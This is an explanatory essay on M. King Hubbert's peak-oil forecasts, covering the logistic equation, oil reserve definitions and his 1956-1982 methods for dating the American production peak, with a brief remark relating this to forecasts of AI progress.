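# Hubbert's peak-oil curves and the problem of calling an S-curve's turning point too early

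## How an S-curve works and what oil statistics measure

Peak oil is the point at which the yearly oil output of a field, a country or the world reaches its maximum and starts to decline. The best-known form of the idea comes from *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), a paper for the American Petroleum Institute in which M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, drew bell-shaped curves of past and future production. The more optimistic of his two curves for the United States peaked around 1970, and American output did peak in 1970, though it eventually climbed above that level. His world curve peaked at 12.5 billion barrels (Gb) a year in about 2000, but Jones and Willms (2018), in *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*, point out that the world passed that rate in 1966 and was producing 35 Gb a year by 2016. Other forecasters fitted similar curves to newer data and put the world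 peak in 2009 or 2013, but output later rose past those forecasts too. The reasons these forecasts failed matter to anyone who claims that the steepest part of a rising curve is over, whether the curve tracks oil output or the abilities of AI systems.

### The logistic equation

The logistic curve, or S-curve, grows almost exponentially at first, then slows, then levels off at a ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised it in the 1830s and 1840s as a model of population growth. Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand and used the logistic equation in later papers.

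Let Q be cumulative production, meaning all the oil a region has produced up to a given date, and let K be the ceiling, all the oil it will ever produce. Yearly output is then the rate at which Q grows, dQ/dt. The logistic equation is:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/K)

Without the bracket, the equation would describe exponential growth at rate r, so r = 0.07 would mean that cumulative production grows by 7% a year. The bracket is the share of the oil still to be produced. It is close to 1 at the beginning and shrinks towards 0 as Q approaches K. While Q is small, K hardly affects the right-hand side, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

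The equation has an exact solution, and one step on the way to it has a simple meaning. Separating the variables and integrating gives

Q/(K − Q) = e^(r(t − m))

where t is the date and m is the date at which a region has produced exactly half its oil. On the left is the ratio of the oil already produced to the oil still to come. On a logistic curve that ratio grows exponentially, at the rate r, from start to finish. Rearranging for Q gives the S-curve itself:

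Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

What about the peak? Plotted against Q, yearly output rQ(1 − Q/K) is a parabola that equals zero at Q = 0 and again at Q = K. Its top lies halfway between, at K/2, and putting K/2 into the equation gives a peak rate of rK/4. Take a ceiling of 200 Gb and r = 0.07 a year. The peak then comes when the region has produced 100 Gb, and output at the peak is 0.07 × 200 / 4 = 3.5 Gb a year. These are numbers of American size: the United States produced 3.5 Gb in 1970, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. At five stages of its life, the example region looks like this:

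| Oil produced so far (Gb) | Share of ceiling | Yearly output (Gb) | Growth of cumulative production, per year | Growth of yearly output, per year | Years from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.67 | 6.7% | 6.3% | −42 |
| 20 | 10% | 1.26 | 6.3% | 5.6% | −31 |
| 42 | 21% | 2.33 | 5.5% | 4.0% | −19 |
| 100 | 50% | 3.50 | 3.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 158 | 79% | 2.33 | 1.5% | −4.0% | +19 |

To explain why oil might follow this equation, Jones and Willms take Q as a stand-in for the size of the oil economy, whose wells, pipelines and customers drive further growth. The bracket stands for the growing difficulty of extraction as less oil remains. But the physicist Alfred Cavallo argues in effect, in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), that no law of physics, chemistry or geology compels cumulative production to take this path, and that prices and politics can hold output well below what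 the wells could deliver.

Cavallo is right about the exact shape. The rationale explains why growth should slow down eventually, but not why the percentage growth of Q should fall in a straight line as Q rises. That straight line puts the peak at exactly half the ceiling and makes the decline a mirror image of the rise. Hubbert's own 1956 paper has a counterexample in Ohio, where output rose steeply from 1884, peaked in about 1896, and then declined slowly for the next sixty years.

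### What "turning point" can mean

People who say that a growing quantity has turned a corner may mean quite different events, which can be decades apart on a logistic curve.

The turning point of an S-curve usually means its inflection point, where the cumulative curve stops getting steeper. For oil, this is when production peaks. The amount added to the total each year grows until then and shrinks afterward. The total keeps rising after the peak, and on a logistic curve half of the eventual total is still to be produced.

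The bell-shaped curve of yearly output has an earlier inflection on the way up, where the yearly increase in output is largest and begins to shrink. Korkmaz, Oda and Başustaoğlu (2018), in *A Study Over Determination of Asymptotic Deceleration and Absolute Acceleration Points*, derive its position by setting the third derivative of the logistic to zero. It occurs when cumulative production is (3 − √3)/6, or about 21%, of the ceiling, ln(2 + √3)/r years before the midpoint. In the example that is 42 Gb, about 19 years before the peak. Output is then exactly two-thirds of its eventual maximum, so it will still grow by half.

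A logistic curve has no inflection on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on such an axis stand for equal percentage changes, so exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the slope of a logistic is its percentage growth rate, r(1 − Q/K). This rate falls from the start, so the curve bends downward everywhere, as does the curve of yearly output on the same axis. Anyone who dates the "departure from the straight line" is dating the moment when the bend became large enough to see. In the example, the growth rate of cumulative production has fallen from 7% to 6.3% by the time the region has produced a tenth of its oil, 31 years before the peak.

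American oil went through all of these events. Hubbert noted in 1956 that crude output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 until 1930, when it departed from a straight line on logarithmic paper. He put the inflection point of the output curve at about 1952. Output peaked in 1970. With that peak and r = 0.07, the formula gives an inflection in 1951, very close to Hubbert's estimate, though he was judging by eye from only a few years of data beyond the bend.

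There is more reason to doubt that the 1930 break shows output approaching a ceiling, because a fall in demand can also bend the output curve on logarithmic paper. Cavallo notes that American demand for oil fell by 22% between 1929 and 1932, while oil from the newly discovered giant East Texas field was flooding the market.

### What the oil figures count

The oil industry calls the ceiling K the ultimately recoverable resource (URR), which is the total a region will ever produce, including past output. Some authors write "ultimate recovery" or "EUR" instead. Only the cumulative production part is measured, by operators who meter the oil as it leaves the field. A forecaster must add an estimate of what known fields will still yield and a guess at what explorers have yet to find.

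The URR is considerably smaller than the oil in the ground, because much of the oil in a reservoir stays in the rock whatever the operator does. The recovery factor is the share of the oil in place that comes out. If a field holds 1 Gb and its recovery factor rises from 30% to 40%, the recoverable oil rises by a third without any new discovery. Hubbert's paper cites a 1955 survey of Illinois, which estimated that existing fields had 0.5 Gb of reserves recoverable by primary methods, which rely largely on the reservoir's natural pressure, and another 1.0 Gb recoverable by water flooding, in which operators pump water underground to push more oil towards the wells. Water flooding therefore tripled the oil that remained to be recovered from those fields.

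Proved reserves are the narrowest of the common figures and the one that newspapers usually quote. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) defines them in *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024* (2026) as the volumes that geological and engineering data show, with reasonable certainty, to be recoverable "under existing economic and operating conditions". The Society of Petroleum Engineers takes reasonable certainty to mean at least 90% confidence. Its *Glossary of terms used in petroleum reserves resources definitions* labels proved reserves 1P, proved plus probable reserves 2P, and the total of proved, probable and possible reserves 3P.

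Everything the EIA's definition of proved reserves depends on can change from one year to the next. New wells improve the data, engineers improve the techniques, and the price of oil moves. When prices fall, some oil may no longer be worth producing, and it drops out of the count even though it is still in the ground. Grape (2025), in *U.S. proved reserves fell in 2023 from 2022 record*, attributes American operators' lower estimates for 2023 to falling prices. The cut was larger in 2020, when revisions and other adjustments removed 8.4 Gb from a stock of 47.2 Gb, but proved reserves were at a record high two years later.

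It is tempting to read proved reserves as a fuel gauge, and the American figures show why this goes wrong. At the end of 2014, according to the EIA's tables, operators had proved reserves of 39.9 Gb. Over the next ten years they produced 40.7 Gb, more than the entire stock. At the end of 2024 they had 46.0 Gb left. Extensions of known fields and new discoveries had added 51.0 Gb over the decade, while revisions and other changes had taken away a net 16.2 Gb. (Most of the remaining difference comes from fields that changed hands.)

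This was also true before the shale era. In January 1956, US proved reserves of crude oil were 30.0 Gb, or about twelve years of output at the 1955 rate. At the end of 2014, they were again about twelve years of output. Anyone who read the 1956 ratio as the time left would have expected the country to run out of oil in about 1968. Proving oil costs money, and a company has little reason to prove more than it expects to need for some years ahead. Proved reserves are therefore closer to a working inventory than to an estimate of all the oil that could ever be produced.

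Reserve growth is the upward revision of the recoverable oil in fields that explorers have already found. Some of it follows from the definition of reserves, because if an estimate must have a 90% chance of being met or exceeded, most fields should end up producing more than their first estimate. But new techniques can raise estimates much further than this caution alone would. Jones and Willms describe the Hibernia field off Newfoundland. Before production began in 1997, the operators' application put the recoverable oil at 563 million barrels and the life of the field at about twenty years. By the time Hibernia produced its billionth barrel in December 2016, the expected total was 1.6 billion, with production continuing until about 2040. The oil still to be recovered exceeded the original estimate for the whole field. Part of the increase came from new ways of extending wells horizontally.

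Oil statistics differ in which liquids they count. Some cover only crude oil, while others add condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas at the surface, and sometimes also the liquids that processing plants extract from gas. In January 1956 the United States had proved reserves of 30.0 Gb of crude, or 35.4 Gb when all liquids are counted, a difference of 18%. The EIA's reserve tables include condensate but not plant liquids. Hubbert's ceilings were for crude alone, while Jones and Willms compared them with a world series from the oil company BP that includes natural-gas liquids. This somewhat exaggerates Hubbert's error on the world peak, but it cannot explain a gap between 12.5 and 35 Gb a year.

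Oil is also classed as conventional or tight. Conventional oil collects in porous reservoirs, from which it flows to a well fairly easily. Tight oil sits in shale and other rock with such low permeability that it hardly flows until operators drill long horizontal wells through the layer and fracture the rock with high-pressure fluid. In 2024 shale formations supplied about 3.0 of the 4.8 Gb that the United States produced and held 60% of the country's proved reserves.

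Tight oil also shows the problem with treating K as a constant. Hubbert reasoned that industry was drawing down "an initially fixed supply". The oil in the rock is fixed, since it took some 500 million years to form, but K in the equation is recoverable oil, and his estimates of it covered only oil "producible by methods now in use". In 1956 that excluded oil that needed long horizontal wells and large-scale fracturing, however much of it geologists might have known about.

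## 1956: Hubbert's hand-drawn forecasts

When Hubbert presented his paper to the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956, Americans had been hearing for half a century that their oil was about to run out. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *This Week in Petroleum History, January 19* mentions a 1950 report that counted six such alarms. Many of them came from dividing the country's reserves by that year's output and calling the result the number of years left. A former chairman of the Institute's committee on reserves complained in 1950 that this had "almost developed into a habit", as Porter (1995) recounts in *Are We Running Out of Oil*. The result looks worst when output is growing quickly. Between 1918 and 1924, American output doubled while proved reserves grew by only a fifth, and the result fell from about sixteen years to ten or eleven, according to figures in *1950 US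 Crude Petroleum Reserve Productive Capacity* (1950), a report on the U.S. Department of Energy's website.

In 1909 David Day of the US Geological Survey (USGS) made the first national estimate of remaining recoverable oil, about 15 Gb within a range of 10 to 24 Gb. According to Madureira's *Estimating Oil Reserves*, that would last 80 years at the 1909 rate of use, but less than 25 if use kept growing as it had. Day conceded that his estimate was "a matter largely of conjecture" (Stern 2012, *Oil Scarcity Ideology in US National Security Policy, 1909-1980*). By Porter's figures, the country produced about 31 Gb between Day's estimate and the end of 1946, and still had 21 Gb of proved reserves. Porter allows that Day may have meant only the fields known in 1909.

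Ten years later, David White, the chief geologist of the USGS, did more than divide the remaining oil by annual consumption. White (1919), in *The Unmined Supply of Petroleum in the United States*, put past output at 4.6 Gb and the oil left at 6.74 Gb, about seventeen years of consumption. But he saw that nobody could extract the oil that fast. Explorers would need more than twenty years to find many of the pools, and he expected output to dwindle over as long as seventy-five years. Such a long decline meant that the peak had to come soon, "probably within five and possibly within two years".

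Hubbert made nearly the same argument in 1956. White's two figures add up to 11.3 Gb, and at the rate of production then, the country would have produced half of that in about three more years. White's reasoning was sound enough, given the total, but American wells yielded 28.6 Gb between his count and the end of 1946, more than four times what he thought was left. In 1920 he had allowed for an error of up to 25%, according to Kovarik's *The oil reserve fallacy*.

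The fear returned during the Second World War. In 1943 the Oil & Gas Journal reported a "growing opinion" that American output had peaked, in an item that Gizmodo reprints. According to the USGS, producing capacity then more than doubled, from about 4.7 million barrels a day near the end of the war to 9.9 million at the start of 1957.

In a discussion at a United Nations conference in 1949, Hubbert conceded that past oil estimates had usually been too low, "often grossly so". He argued that the newer ones were more trustworthy because geologists had based them on a detailed inventory of the world's sedimentary rocks. Deming (2023), who quotes the exchange in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, thinks Hubbert underestimated the difficulty. Geologists had made this kind of claim before. In 1922 the USGS and a professional association of petroleum geologists announced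 that they could estimate reserves "with far greater completeness and accuracy than ever before", and put the remaining American oil at about 9 Gb.

### The area method

Hubbert began by arguing that American oil output could not keep growing at its early rate. Up to 1930 it had doubled about every 8.7 years. He pointed out that ten doublings would raise the 1903 output of 100 million barrels to about 100 billion barrels a year. Such fast growth also makes the past a poor guide to how long a resource will last. The United States had produced about 53 billion barrels by the end of 1955, the first half in eighty years and the second half in sixteen.

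Those sixteen years also show that growth slowed after 1930, since cumulative production would have doubled in 8.7 years on the old trend. Hubbert used the slowdown only as evidence that exponential growth ends, and did not try to calculate the date of the peak from it.

For the date he relied on two rules. The first is that the output of any finite resource begins at zero and must return to zero when the resource is gone. The second comes from calculus. If P(t) is yearly output, the area under the curve of P against time is the oil produced so far, and the area under the entire curve is the URR:

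∫ P(t) dt = URR, from the first barrel to the last

A country that produces 3 Gb a year for ten years adds 30 Gb to the area under its production curve. A curve drawn too tall or too wide therefore implies more oil than the country has.

Both rules hold for any finite resource, but together they don't fix the date of the peak. A low, wide curve and a tall, narrow one can enclose the same area, and Hubbert had written in 1949 that there was "an infinity of different shapes". So he also needed a figure for the URR and a judgment about the shape. Boyle and Bentley (2008), in *Global oil depletion*, describe the 1956 method as an industry estimate of the total combined with a hand-drawn curve. Hubbert did not fit an equation to the production record. He used the record to draw the left-hand part of the curve and to work out how much of the area was already used up.

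### Where the 150 Gb came from

Hubbert started from an estimate by Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey who had studied the world's sedimentary basins one by one. Weeks put the URR of the American land area at 110 Gb, assuming the production practices of about 1948. For the seabed, the USGS had estimated 9 Gb off Texas, 4 Gb off Louisiana and 2 Gb off California. Olaf Jenkins of the California Division of Mines thought California had 4 Gb, which raised the offshore sum to 17 Gb, and Hubbert rounded this up to 20. He then raised Weeks's land figure to 130 Gb because he thought the production record of the previous two decades, helped by better recovery, made 110 look somewhat low. He gave no calculation for this increase, which brought the total to 150 Gb.

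Hubbert checked the total against an estimate by another oil geologist, Wallace Pratt, who expected 170 Gb of all liquids. Applying the ratio of crude to all liquids in proved reserves reduces Pratt's figure to 144 Gb of crude. Hubbert called the agreement substantial. An article in AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, stresses that Hubbert took his total from Weeks and Pratt, whose separate estimates were both close to 150 Gb. That makes the two estimates sound closer than they were, since Weeks's own figure was 110 Gb and covered only land.

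Some estimates were much larger. In Porter's table, the 1956 figures range from Pratt's 145 Gb to the US Department of the Interior's 300 Gb, with Joseph Pogue and Kenneth Hill of the Chase Manhattan Bank at 165 Gb. Weeks raised his estimate to 204 Gb in 1958 and to 391 Gb in a 1960 paper, though he may have been counting more kinds of oil by then.

### Counting rectangles

Hubbert plotted American output on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 Gb. With a URR of 150 Gb, the area under the complete curve had to equal six rectangles. By January 1956 the country had produced 52.5 Gb, a little over two rectangles, so about four were left. Output was 2.42 Gb in 1955 and still rising, so the peak had to be higher and later. But because output from old fields declines slowly, much of the remaining area had to lie under a long decline, and a longer climb would leave less area for it. Hubbert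 found it "almost impossible" to draw anything much different from a curve that peaks in about 1965 and then falls about as fast as it rose.

If the fall in production mirrors the rise, the peak comes when half of the oil has been produced. Half of 150 Gb is 75 Gb, which was 22.5 Gb more than had been produced so far, or nine years of production at 2.5 Gb a year. A steeper fall would have allowed a later peak.

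Hubbert then supposed that the total was 50 Gb too low, an amount equal to eight fields the size of East Texas. The area under the curve could now cover eight rectangles, almost six of which were still to be filled, but this delayed the peak in his drawing only until about 1970.

The logistic equation gives similar dates without any drawing. Suppose that the curve must pass through the figures for mid-1955, when output was 2.42 Gb a year and cumulative production was about 51.3 Gb. The growth rate and the years from then to the peak follow from the ceiling K:

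r = 2.42 / [51.3 × (1 − 51.3/K)]

years to peak = ln[(K − 51.3)/51.3] / r

For K = 150, r is 0.072 and the peak comes 9.1 years later, in 1964. Here are the results for Hubbert's two totals and for the Interior Department's:

| URR (Gb) | Rectangles in all | Rectangles left in 1956 | Peak as Hubbert drew it | Peak on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 | 3.9 | about 1965 | 1964 |
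| 200 | 8 | 5.9 | about 1970 | 1972 |
| 300 | 12 | 9.9 | not drawn | 1983 |

Small errors in the ceiling have little effect on the peak date. In Hubbert's two curves, a third more oil delays the peak by only five years. But doubling the ceiling delays it by about nineteen years on the logistic curve, and anyone who believed the Interior Department had no reason to expect a peak before the 1980s. The oil economist Richard Gonzalez was among them. As Deming recounts, he wrote in 1957 that totals of 150 to 200 Gb would prove conservative because techniques would improve and explorers would find more oil.

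Hubbert's correct date, 1970, came from his 200 Gb curve, which he introduced with "If we suppose". He argued for 150 Gb and used 200 Gb to show how little a 50 Gb error would matter. The paper doesn't quite support Deming, who reads 200 Gb as Hubbert's outer limit of what was possible, or the writer in AAPG Explorer, who thinks Hubbert found 150 Gb too low and added the rest arbitrarily.

### The other forecasts

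For world oil, Hubbert again began with Weeks, who had estimated about 1,000 Gb, including 155 Gb for the Middle East. But Pratt had since reported proved reserves of 230 Gb of liquids in the Middle East, more than Weeks had expected the region ever to produce. Hubbert raised its share to 375 Gb, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude figure, bringing the world total to 1,250 Gb. This revision casts doubt on his 1949 claim about careful inventories of sedimentary rocks, because Weeks's estimate was such an inventory and was badly out of date within a few years.

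Each rectangle on the world chart stood for 250 Gb, so the area under the curve could cover five rectangles. The production record hardly constrained the curve's shape, since the world had used only about 7% of its oil and gas, so Hubbert had to assume a height for the peak. He chose two and a half times the production rate at the time, which put the peak at about 2000, and he noted that a different height would move the date. World output passed that height decades before 2000.

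Hubbert adopted Pratt's total of 850 trillion cubic feet for American natural gas and checked it against his own oil estimate. He estimated that 97.5 Gb of oil remained to be produced, and proved reserves held about 7,500 cubic feet of gas per barrel of oil, which implied 730 trillion cubic feet of remaining gas. Adding the 130 trillion already produced gave 860 trillion. The lower ratio in 1955 output would have given only 540 trillion, but Hubbert thought the reserves were a better sample. This is a weak check on the gas forecast, because if his 150 Gb total for oil was too low, the gas total would be too low as well.

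Gas output was about 10 trillion cubic feet a year and still rising steeply. Hubbert thought it could reach at most about 14 trillion if the curve was to leave room for a long decline, which put the peak at about 1970. Pratt had also projected gas consumption for 1965 and 1975. His 1965 figure fitted Hubbert's curve well, but the curve could not reach his 1975 figure without a total well above 850 trillion, and Hubbert kept his total at 850 trillion.

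The Texas forecasts were not independent of the national ones. Hubbert gave the state 40% of each national total, judging by its share of output and proved reserves, and drew curves of much the same shape. He also applied the method to coal, where he again had to assume the height of the peak. His complete set of forecasts was as follows:

| Resource | URR | Assumed height of the peak | Date of the peak |
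|---|---|---|---|
| US oil | 150 Gb | none stated | about 1965 |
| US oil, higher total | 200 Gb | none stated | about 1970 |
| Texas oil | 60 Gb | none stated | about 1965 |
| World oil | 1,250 Gb | 2.5 times the 1956 rate | about 2000 |
| US natural gas | 850 trillion cubic feet | about 14 trillion cubic feet a year | about 1970 |
| Texas natural gas | 340 trillion cubic feet | none stated | about 1970 |
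| World coal | 2,600 billion metric tons | about 3 times the 1956 rate | about 2150 |
| US coal | 950 billion short tons | about 4 times the 1956 rate | about 2150 |

A change of definition can lower a ceiling as well as raise it, and one had recently shrunk the estimate of the world's coal. Earlier surveys had counted about 6,000 billion metric tons of coal in the ground, including thin and deep seams that nobody was likely to mine. Excluding those seams reduced the figure to 5,000 billion, and allowing for a 50% loss in mining halved that to 2,500 billion.

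Hubbert did not expect the country to run short of energy. He thought it could make liquid fuels from coal, oil shale and tar sands as output from its oil fields declined. Much of the paper is about uranium, and he drew nuclear power growing at 10% a year, though he suspected the real rate might be twice that.

### Illinois and the single peak

In full, Hubbert's first rule is that output returns to zero "after passing through one or several maxima". The wording was deliberate, since Deming finds nearly the same words in papers Hubbert published in 1941 and 1949. The 1956 paper also includes an example with two peaks.

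Illinois is an example of a state whose oil output peaked twice. Ice sheets had buried almost all of the state under sediment, so the first explorers, from about 1905, had only a few rock outcrops to guide them. Within about five years they had made most of the discoveries that this method allowed. Output peaked in 1908 at nearly 34 million barrels, according to the USGS, and the fields then declined for some 25 years without new finds. In 1937 explorers began to use the seismograph, which maps buried rock by recording shock waves that pass through it. Output reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first.

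A forecaster who applied the area method to Illinois in 1935 would have gotten a low total from the known fields, and a quarter of a century of falling output would have seemed to confirm it. Both of Hubbert's rules would still have held, because the later oil made the area larger. The forecast would have failed because its estimate of the URR was too low.

Hubbert forecast a third wave of oil production in Illinois, about as large as everything before it. State geologists expected about 4 Gb in all, counting water flooding and a deep layer of rock that nobody had yet explored. Each square on Hubbert's chart stood for 0.5 Gb, so the curve could cover eight squares, and production to date had filled three and a half. Since output had fallen a long way from its peak, the remaining four and a half squares implied another large wave. He thought a fourth wave unlikely.

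Deming argues that Hubbert drew the United States with a single peak because he assumed, without justification, that the country would follow Ohio, his other example of an old producing area, and ignored the contrary example of Illinois. Even Ohio eventually broke the pattern. It produced more than 27 million barrels in 2019, exceeding its 1890s peak.

Hubbert answered this objection much later, in a 1982 paper that Boyle and Bentley quote. He wrote that small regions have irregular curves, but that in an area as large as the United States or the world the irregularities tend to cancel and leave a smooth curve with one main peak. This argument is reasonable for local accidents, since one state's decline will often overlap with another's rise. It is much weaker for a new technique, like the one that caused the second peak in Illinois, because a technique can spread through every state in a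 few years and raise their production together.

Hubbert dealt more carefully with improvements in recovery. Operators were recovering only about a third of the oil underground in 1956, and he expected that share to grow. But because water flooding and similar methods work slowly, he judged that no improvement over the next ten or fifteen years would change the date of the peak much. He expected such improvements to make the decline gentler than he had drawn it. His judgment about the date seems fair, since even raising the share from a third to 44% would yield only the extra 50 Gb of his second curve.

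Hubbert counted oil shale separately. He estimated that Americans could obtain 1,000 Gb of oil from it, nearly seven times his total for crude. Oil shale contains solid organic matter that turns into oil only when heated, so it is different from tight oil, which does not appear in the paper. Leaving oil shale out was defensible in a forecast of crude oil from existing methods, but it means that the American curve was never a forecast of all the oil the country might produce.

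The American forecast allowed for a larger total and for slow gains in recovery, but not for a second wave. Neither curve rises again after its peak, and Hubbert gave no reason in 1956 for ruling this out. American output was still climbing, and the first peak and its decline took up most of the area his total allowed under each curve, leaving little room for another large wave. A second wave would have needed more oil than he had counted, so he could be no more confident in a single peak than in his totals of 150 and 200 Gb. According to Boyle and Bentley, by 1962 Hubbert had stopped relying on other geologists for the total and had begun to estimate it with a logistic curve, from the record of discoveries, reserves and production.

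## 1959 to 1982: fitted logistic curves and the 1970 American peak

Hubbert's 1956 forecast depended on other geologists' estimates of the American URR, which soon began to rise. Published figures went from 150–200 Gb in 1956 to 250, 300, 400 and finally 590 Gb within about five years. Hubbert thought his colleagues had almost no new information to justify the increases. He said they had been comfortable with 150–200 Gb until he showed that it implied a peak within fifteen years, a conclusion they could avoid only by multiplying the total. This may be unfair to some of them. Either way, the area method could no longer give a useful date, since it put the peak at about 1965 for the lowest estimate and just before 2000 for the highest. Over the next two decades, Hubbert worked out several ways to get the date, and eventually the URR, from the industry's records.

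### The lag between discovery and output

Hubbert relied on cumulative proved discoveries, the oil produced up to a given date plus the proved reserves at that date. At the start of 1956 this was 82.5 Gb, with 52.5 Gb already produced and 30.0 Gb in reserves. Cumulative discoveries follow an S-curve much like that of cumulative production, but earlier. Since 1925, production had lagged discoveries by a nearly constant ten to eleven years.

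Hubbert (1959), in *Techniques of Prediction with Applications to Petroleum Industry*, used this lag to forecast the peak without estimating the URR. Cumulative discoveries had grown fastest in about 1952 or 1953, so he expected output to peak between 1962 and 1964. He checked this against proved reserves, which are the gap between the two S-curves and should be largest about halfway between the two peaks, when discoveries are slowing and output is still rising. Reserves did seem to have reached their maximum late in 1957.

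The forecast was six to eight years early, because discoveries had not yet peaked when Hubbert thought they had. By 1962 he put the discovery peak at about 1957 and the maximum of proved reserves at about 1962. With three more years of data, his estimates of both turning points had moved by four or five years. Yearly discovery figures vary widely, and a few poor years in the mid-1950s had looked like the start of a decline.

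Later reviewers trace Hubbert's use of the logistic curve to this 1959 paper, although its published abstract uses only the lag. Hubbert said he chose the logistic while preparing his next forecast, after several other equations had failed to fit the data.

### The 1962 fit

In March 1961 President Kennedy asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on natural resources, and Hubbert wrote the energy report for the Academy's committee. He fitted the curve of cumulative proved discoveries first, because it led production by about a decade and seemed to have passed its inflection point.

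To find the ceiling K, Hubbert tried different values and calculated (K − Q)/Q for each year, the ratio of the oil still to be discovered to the oil already discovered. On a logistic curve this ratio shrinks exponentially, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. The line flattens if K is too high and curves downward if K is too low. The straightest line came from K = 170 Gb, with r = 0.0687 a year.

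The dates then follow from a short calculation. In 1901 the ratio was 46.8, and discoveries peak when it has fallen to 1, with half of the oil found:

years from 1901 to the discovery peak = ln(46.8) / 0.0687 = 56

That gives 1957, and since the lag had averaged 10.5 years, output should peak in mid-1967, at rK/4 = 0.0687 × 170 / 4 = 2.92 Gb a year. Hubbert made this precise calculation later. In 1962 he read the dates off his graphs and expected the peak near the end of the decade. Alfred Cavallo notes in the Oil & Gas Journal that Hubbert also allowed for a URR of up to 225 Gb, which gave a range of peak dates from 1967 to 1973. Cavallo's own curves fit the same production data almost as well with much larger ceilings.

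Accounting can explain much of the steady lag between cumulative discoveries and cumulative production. Companies held proved reserves equal to about twelve years of output. Cumulative production reaches today's cumulative discoveries once operators have produced an amount equal to today's reserves. That takes twelve years if output is flat and ten or eleven if it is growing slowly, however much oil is left to find. The lag alone therefore revealed little about the ceiling. The slowdown in discoveries was the important evidence, but discoveries can also slow when companies see no need to prove more oil.

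Cavallo gives a separate reason to take the slowdown seriously. Explorers had found about five large fields a year between 1945 and 1950, but only about one a year in the 1950s. Output was still growing, and sustaining that growth would have required more and more small fields.

### Oil found per foot drilled

When prices or demand change the pace of drilling, a curve plotted against time bends. To avoid this, in 1967 Hubbert measured discoveries against the total depth of exploratory wells, in units of 100 million feet. American explorers had drilled fifteen units by late 1966.

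Hubbert had to credit each field's oil to the year it was discovered, so he needed to correct for reserve growth. He tracked how estimates for fields of the same age rose over time and extrapolated the trend. On the curve he fitted to data up to 1972, a field's reported size ten years after discovery was about 58% of its eventual reported size. In the 1967 study, the correction added about 25 Gb, bringing the oil in known fields to 136 Gb.

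The first four units of drilling had found an average of between 20 and 30 Gb per unit, or 200 to 300 barrels per foot. The fifteenth found 3.5 Gb, about 35 barrels per foot. Hubbert supposed that the rate of finding was proportional to the oil still undiscovered. With h for the footage drilled and β for the fraction by which the rate declines per unit, this means

dQ/dh = β(K − Q)

so the undiscovered oil is the latest rate of finding divided by β. The data gave β = 0.111, and 3.52 / 0.111 is about 32 Gb. Added to the 136 Gb in known fields, that makes a URR of 168 Gb, close to the 170 Gb from the logistic fit.

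Hubbert repeated the exercise with data up to 1972 and got 172 Gb. In 1980 David Root of the USGS, using his own growth correction, got 163 Gb from twenty units of drilling. The similarity of these totals is less reassuring than it looks. Between Hubbert's first study and Root's, five more units of drilling and larger estimates for old fields raised the discovered total by about 22 Gb, whereas the 1967 curve left room for only 13.5 Gb. Root's total was still lower because the method makes undiscovered oil proportional to the oil found in the last unit of drilling, which was only 8.6 barrels per foot.

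### Hubbert linearization

Hubbert did not publish a full derivation of his curves until 1982. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (2000), he had been "somewhat reticent" about the mathematics in 1974. The 1982 paper grew out of a talk at a government symposium, and Boyle and Bentley consider it an excellent summary of his methods.

He began by treating output as a function of Q instead of time. Cumulative production has definite limits, 0 and K, while the start and end of the production curve fade out gradually. A function of this kind can be written as a series:

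dQ/dt = c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …

Output is zero before the first barrel, so c₀ = 0. It must also be zero when Q reaches K, and the shortest series that can do this has two terms:

dQ/dt = c₁Q + c₂Q²

Setting this to zero at Q = K gives c₂ = −c₁/K. With r in place of c₁, the result is rQ(1 − Q/K), the logistic equation. Dividing both sides by Q gives

(dQ/dt)/Q = r − (r/K)Q

This is the equation of a straight line. Hubbert linearization means plotting yearly output divided by cumulative production (Q) against Q and extending the line until it reaches zero, where Q equals K. The forecaster doesn't have to guess K beforehand, which Hubbert did in 1962.

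Two points show how the method works. In mid-1955 the country had produced about 51.3 Gb and was producing 2.42 Gb a year, a ratio of 4.72%. Hubbert's figures for the lower 48 states in mid-1970 imply cumulative production of about 91.2 Gb, and output that year was 3.24 Gb, a ratio of 3.55%. The ratio fell by 1.17 percentage points while operators produced another 39.9 Gb, or about 0.029 points per Gb. At that rate, the ratio would reach zero after another 122 Gb, which puts the URR at about 213 Gb. Extending the line back to zero cumulative production gives r = 6.2%, and the peak comes when cumulative production reaches half of 213 Gb, in about 1975.

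Someone who drew this line in the peak year would have expected output to grow for almost five more years. Texas was limiting output in 1955, which lowered the first ratio and made the line too flat. Hubbert avoided some of this problem by smoothing the data and by using discoveries, which were further along than production. His points scattered widely at first, but those for 1955 to 1980 fell close to a straight line that reached zero at 164.6 Gb.

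The weak step in the derivation is the choice of the shortest series. Hubbert wrote that the curve of output against Q need not be a parabola, and he compared the parabola to the Gaussian curve in statistics, as an idealization of real data. He added that even if the plotted points do not make a straight line, they will still reach the axis at K. They will, but a forecaster partway through the record cannot see the rest of a curved line, and so must assume its shape to find K.

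With data up to 1980, Hubbert's methods gave a total of about 163 Gb of oil for the lower 48 states, give or take 2 Gb. He was willing to consider totals 10% higher on geological grounds and 20% higher if techniques improved as well. The methods agreed much less well for natural gas, giving totals from 810 to 989 trillion cubic feet, of which linearization gave the lowest.

Here are his American oil forecasts in order:

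| Published | Basis | URR (Gb) | Peak of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Other geologists' totals and a hand-drawn curve | 150 or 200 | about 1965 or 1970 |
| 1959 | Lag between discoveries and output | none used | 1962 to 1964 |
| 1962 | Logistic fit to discoveries, plus the lag | 170, perhaps up to 225 | late 1960s, at latest 1973 |
| 1967 | Oil found per foot drilled | 168 | none from this method |
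| 1974 | Both methods, with data up to 1972 | 170 and 172 | already past, or very near |
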